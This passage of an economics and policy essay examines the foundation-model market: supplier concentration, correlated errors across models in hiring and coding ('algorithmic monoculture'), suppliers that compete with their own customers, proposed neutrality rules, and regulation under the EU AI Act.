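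Two features of the AI market work against this. First, an application can switch suppliers, often by changing a few lines of code, so a leading model can lose its customers while it is still available. In EvoArch, an application can't drop a supplier that is still alive. Second, new models keep arriving, whereas past deaths discourage new entrants in the variant of EvoArch that produces ossification. In March 2026, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers, offered 318 models.

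What counts as an item also matters. Developers regularly retire and replace their own models, so a company can stay dominant even though none of its models lasts long. The OpenAI-style API is a better candidate for a kernel, since it has lasted longer than the models OpenAI first offered through it.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Hundreds of models are available, but the model layer could still be narrow if a few companies supply most of what people use. Korinek and Vipra give an economic reason to expect this in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). Developers pay most of a model's cost before anyone uses it, because training requires huge amounts of computing power, data and skilled labor, while serving one more request is cheap. For example, a model that cost $340 million to train has to earn $3.40 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) to recover that cost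 over 100 trillion tokens, but only $0.34 per million over 1,000 trillion. A supplier that handles more tokens can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition among the leading developers but warned that these economies of scale could tip the market toward a few of them.

So far, the estimates suggest the opposite. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) for the sale of model access. The HHI is the sum of companies' squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score.

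| First quarter of | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

Du estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over these three years, and that DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. Entry can be cheaper than the fixed-cost argument suggests. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, against $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and attributes the gap to DeepSeek-V3's design, which needed far less computation.

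The HHI figures are rough because Du had no data on transaction volume and estimated market shares from a proxy without describing it. The direction is believable, but the exact values deserve little weight.

Du describes the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated" and sees less urgency for antitrust action. That label relies on an old threshold. Under the previous US merger guidelines, a market was highly concentrated above 2,500, as Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold to 1,800, where it had also been from 1982 until 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The agencies' new leaders kept the 2023 guidelines when the administration changed in 2025, as Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports. By that standard, a market at 2,086 is still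 highly concentrated. A merger between two suppliers with 8% each would add 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 points, enough for the agencies to presume it illegal. Concentration is also falling more slowly. It fell 925 points in the year to early 2025 and 204 in the year after.

### Why the market shares disagree

The leaders of a concentrated market can still change often. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models and developers in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. No single model dominated every kind of use. One would expect this if customers switch easily or use several suppliers at once (multihoming). The OpenRouter data probably make switching and multihoming look more common than they are, because the service exists to let people reach many models through one account.

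*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models, which customers can use only on their developers' terms, had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per token as open models, since (96/80) ÷ (4/20) = 6. In July 2026, however, the leading US labs had only 23% of usage on OpenRouter.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to, because "closed models" and "leading US labs" are different groups and the figures come from different years, between which cheap open-weight models improved. OpenRouter also handles only part of the market. Big companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, and conversations in a developer's own chatbot don't go through OpenRouter. Du's estimate for the wider market gives OpenAI alone 34% in early 2026, more than all the leading US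 labs together had on OpenRouter a few months later.

A lab's share of tokens can also be very different from its share of revenue. If the US labs' tokens still cost six times as much as everyone else's, their 23% of the tokens on OpenRouter would bring in about 64% of the revenue. Token share better shows which models applications run on, but revenue matters more for Korinek and Vipra's argument because it helps pay for training the next model.

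## What follows from reliance on a few models: shared errors and control

The most important difference between IP and a foundation model is that IP carries content unchanged, while a model produces it. If an email contains a mistake, the sender made it, and IP does not spread it to other people's emails. A defect in a model, however, can appear in every application built on it.

### Five chances or one

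Suppose five employers screen the same qualified applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use one model that gives them the same answer about each applicant, the chance is 1 in 10.

The employers make 50,000 wrong rejections in total either way. With independent screeners, about 41,000 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but only one person is wrongly rejected by all five employers. With the shared model, all five wrongly reject the same 10,000 people, and the other 90,000 are not wrongly rejected by any. An employer that checks only its own error rate will see no difference. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes an applicant's several tries under a shared model as closer to a single try.

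This arithmetic counts rejections, not people left without a job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that employers with a fixed number of jobs will still fill them, so a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. They also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes the exclusion of a whole race or gender more likely in general, because an extremely biased algorithm would shut a group out everywhere, but one without extreme bias would keep any employer from doing so. Their point about numbers is sound for hiring but weaker for loans, because a bank can approve everyone above a certain score, so rejecting one applicant need not free up a loan for another.

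A shared algorithm can also do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. Welfare is the total value of the people hired.

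Their theorem needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either ranking must be better on average than the second name on the same ranking. A firm that hires second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose, whatever the other does, even though welfare would be higher if both kept their own evaluators.

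For example, suppose there is one excellent candidate and two unsuitable ones. Each firm's evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either is wrong, the excellent candidate is equally likely to come second or third.

| | Each firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own evaluators | 44% | 88% |
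| Only one uses the algorithm | 50.5% with it, 40.5% without | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both switch, both end up worse off than before. If the first firm misses the excellent candidate, a second firm has a 70% chance of finding them with its own evaluator, but only a 50% chance with the same ranking. The effect disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. At 80% accuracy, the chance that at least one firm finds the excellent candidate would be 90% with the shared algorithm, compared with 88% with separate evaluators.

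Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, however many firms and sources of advice there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They find this reassuring, but losing half would still be a lot. That figure is a worst case, and in the example above the drop is only from 91% to 85%. The proof assumes that every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. The guarantee weakens as sources become systematically biased, which is when people worry most about a shared algorithm.

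### Whether different models make the same errors

Employers can use different models, since the market for model access is about as concentrated as one with five equal suppliers. If the models' errors were independent, using several of them would solve most of the problem.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second, after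 accounting for accuracy and other features.

The random baseline makes the overlap look somewhat worse than it is, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some may be closer to correct. But that would not explain why two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

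The researchers also simulated a job market with real resumes. Each employer used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When 20 employers used different models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were errors. When every employer used the same model, a much larger share got no interview.

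When each employer could hire only one person, the newest models gave employers the best results, even though their rankings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. As in the example with 80% accuracy, greater accuracy can outweigh some loss of independence. Applicants were also more likely to get a job they preferred when all employers used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highest received several offers and could choose among them.

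Part of the similarity comes from the later stages of training. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten mid-sized open-weight models from ten developers. They compared each base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version, which was trained further to be a useful assistant. The models chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had favored one of the two applicants at random, independently of the other models, the share would have been 1.1%.

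Age, race and gender did not explain most of the added agreement. The post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience, so they may often have agreed because one applicant was better. The results for age are clearer evidence of a shared defect, because the researchers changed only the graduation date on otherwise identical profiles. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training had shifted eight of the ten models against older applicants.

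Evidence from actual hiring comes from an earlier kind of system than foundation models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models rejected 42% of applications on average. If the rejections had been independent, about 3% of people applying to four positions would have been rejected from all four, but 10% were. Among people applying to ten positions, about 0.02% would have been rejected from all ten, but 4% were.

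Pymetrics mostly used different models for different positions, so the employers shared a supplier rather than a single model. But it also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so several models often used the same data. The overlap may therefore come partly from shared data and partly from real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier experiment at 108 large US firms, where rejections looked independent. That experiment used invented resumes designed to be equally appealing, which removed one of the main reasons employers might agree.

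When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. However, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### How much diversity more suppliers add

Software engineers have long had several teams write the same program and taken a vote among the outputs, hoping that the teams' errors would be independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried this with twelve models on 224 programming problems. A single program passed all of a problem's tests 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have raised it to about 95%,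 and the actual gain was 44% of that increase.

When all the programs came from one model, the vote captured less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Using several suppliers is therefore worthwhile, but five suppliers provide much less protection than five independent sources would. Earlier experiments found that separate teams of human programmers also often failed on the same inputs.

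People may want variety in creative work even when there is no error for models to share. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and measured how similar the lists were. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

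In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two answers to the same request look alike on this measure. Even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so an effect remained. Neither study established how varied people's answers would be, and people have long compared time to a river.

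Still, using several suppliers did not add much variety in one study. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Across all the topics, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35% when the prompt asked for something unusual, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

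### Suppliers that compete with their customers

A model's developer can withdraw it from a company, which nobody can do with IP because nobody owns it. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) recounts how Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code.

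A developer can disrupt its customers without meaning to. According to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how programs accessed GPT-3.5. The article gives no cost figures.

A supplier can also keep serving a rival but give it slower responses or fewer features. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, modeled when this pays. One supplier sells access to its model and also sells its own application. It gives rivals worse service than it gives itself if

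α·m·S·(1 − S + s) > p·ρ·η / q.

The left side is the supplier's benefit from winning customers for its own application, where α is how much an application's quality depends on the model, m is the supplier's profit per customer, S is its application's market share and s is each rival's share. The right side is the access-fee income the supplier puts at risk, where p is the fee, ρ is the probability that a rival buys access, q is the quality of service the rival receives and η is how strongly ρ responds to q.

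Suppose α = 0.5, m = 1.67, S = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The left side is 0.23. If p = 0.2, ρ = 0.8, q = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the right side is 0.16, so the supplier gives rivals worse service. If rivals can leave more easily, so that η = 1, the right side rises to 0.32 and the supplier no longer gains by doing this.

The model has only one supplier, although η partly accounts for rivals' ability to switch. It also assumes a flat fee for access. Real suppliers mostly charge by use, so they lose revenue when bad service drives away a rival's customers. The model leaves out this further reason not to degrade service. Besanson applies the model to real companies, using inputs based partly on judgment, and finds that Anthropic's incentive to degrade service is low in consumer products but higher in coding, where Claude Code competes with Anthropic's customers.

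### Neutrality rules and the case against them

Ramzanali and Wheeler want the law to bar model suppliers from unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A supplier could not cut off a customer for competing with it, slow the customer's service to favor its own applications, or use the customer's data to copy the customer's products. As precedents, they cite the rules that required railroads, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve everyone on equal terms. They also point to Internet providers that blocked or slowed competing voice and video services. Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission when it adopted net-neutrality rules against such practices in 2015.

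Equal treatment is easier to define for a network than for a model. A network can forward two companies' packets the same way without regard to their content. A model supplier may have good reasons, such as safety, to treat customers differently. In April 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.7 generally available but restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. A neutrality rule would need an exception for restrictions like this, and a supplier could use the exception to favor its partners. Besanson proposes making the terms of restricted access more transparent.

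Another objection to the concern about suppliers' power is that competition already limits it. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that the leading models are close substitutes, that open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses, and that routing tools remove most of the work of changing suppliers. They expect competition to push the price of model access toward the cost of providing it. Besanson agrees that routing tools weaken suppliers' incentive to mistreat customers, but expects the tools to help less where an application relies on one model's special features.

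Windsurf could still offer other models, but customers who had chosen it for Claude might not accept them. The harm from a cut-off therefore depends on how much better the missing model is for the task and how much warning the customer gets.

Narayanan and Kapur think lasting lock-in is more likely in applications. An AI system used throughout a company accumulates the company's documents, past conversations, custom instructions and ways of working. Even if the company can replace the underlying model in minutes, it may not be able to move all of this. They worry most about AI agents sold as "digital workers", which could come to hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the company. Users can also become attached to a model's manner, as OpenAI found when complaints led it to bring back GPT-4o.

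This would move the chokepoint above the models. Rules on equal access to models would not help a customer whose records and habits are tied to one supplier's application, but a right to take that data elsewhere might. Open protocols could help too. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that more of the value may go to customers and the firms that serve them if open standards keep the layer that coordinates agents thin and replaceable. They want regulators to set portability standards early. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, also favor acting early, arguing that enforcement in search and social media came too late to restore competition.

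### Regulating the models

Governments have reason to focus on models because a handful of developers supply the models for a great many applications, and a regulator can reach all of those applications through those few companies.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, partly takes this approach. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide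 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Rules for models miss much of what happens in applications, as hiring data from pymetrics show. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's. Across all the job applications pymetrics handled, 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants passed, a ratio of 90%. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions with enough data fell below the 80% threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. A developer of a general-purpose model usually knows even less than pymetrics did about who is using its product and for what. The AI Act therefore has separate rules for high-risk uses, including hiring.

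Testing one model at a time also misses errors that several models share. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure how closely different employers' systems agree, which no single employer can see. Kim and colleagues note that public leaderboards already collect much of the data needed to compare models.

Open weights create another gap. Bone and colleagues ran each of their ten models on a single graphics processor. An employer could do the same, and the developer could neither see the requests nor withdraw the model. The AI Act can require a developer to test a model before releasing its weights, but the developer cannot recall every copy if someone finds a defect later.

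Governments can also control a lower layer, the chips that train and run models, as the United States does through export controls. Chips are harder to copy than weights. Controlling them limits who can run models at scale, but it does not correct the errors those models make.
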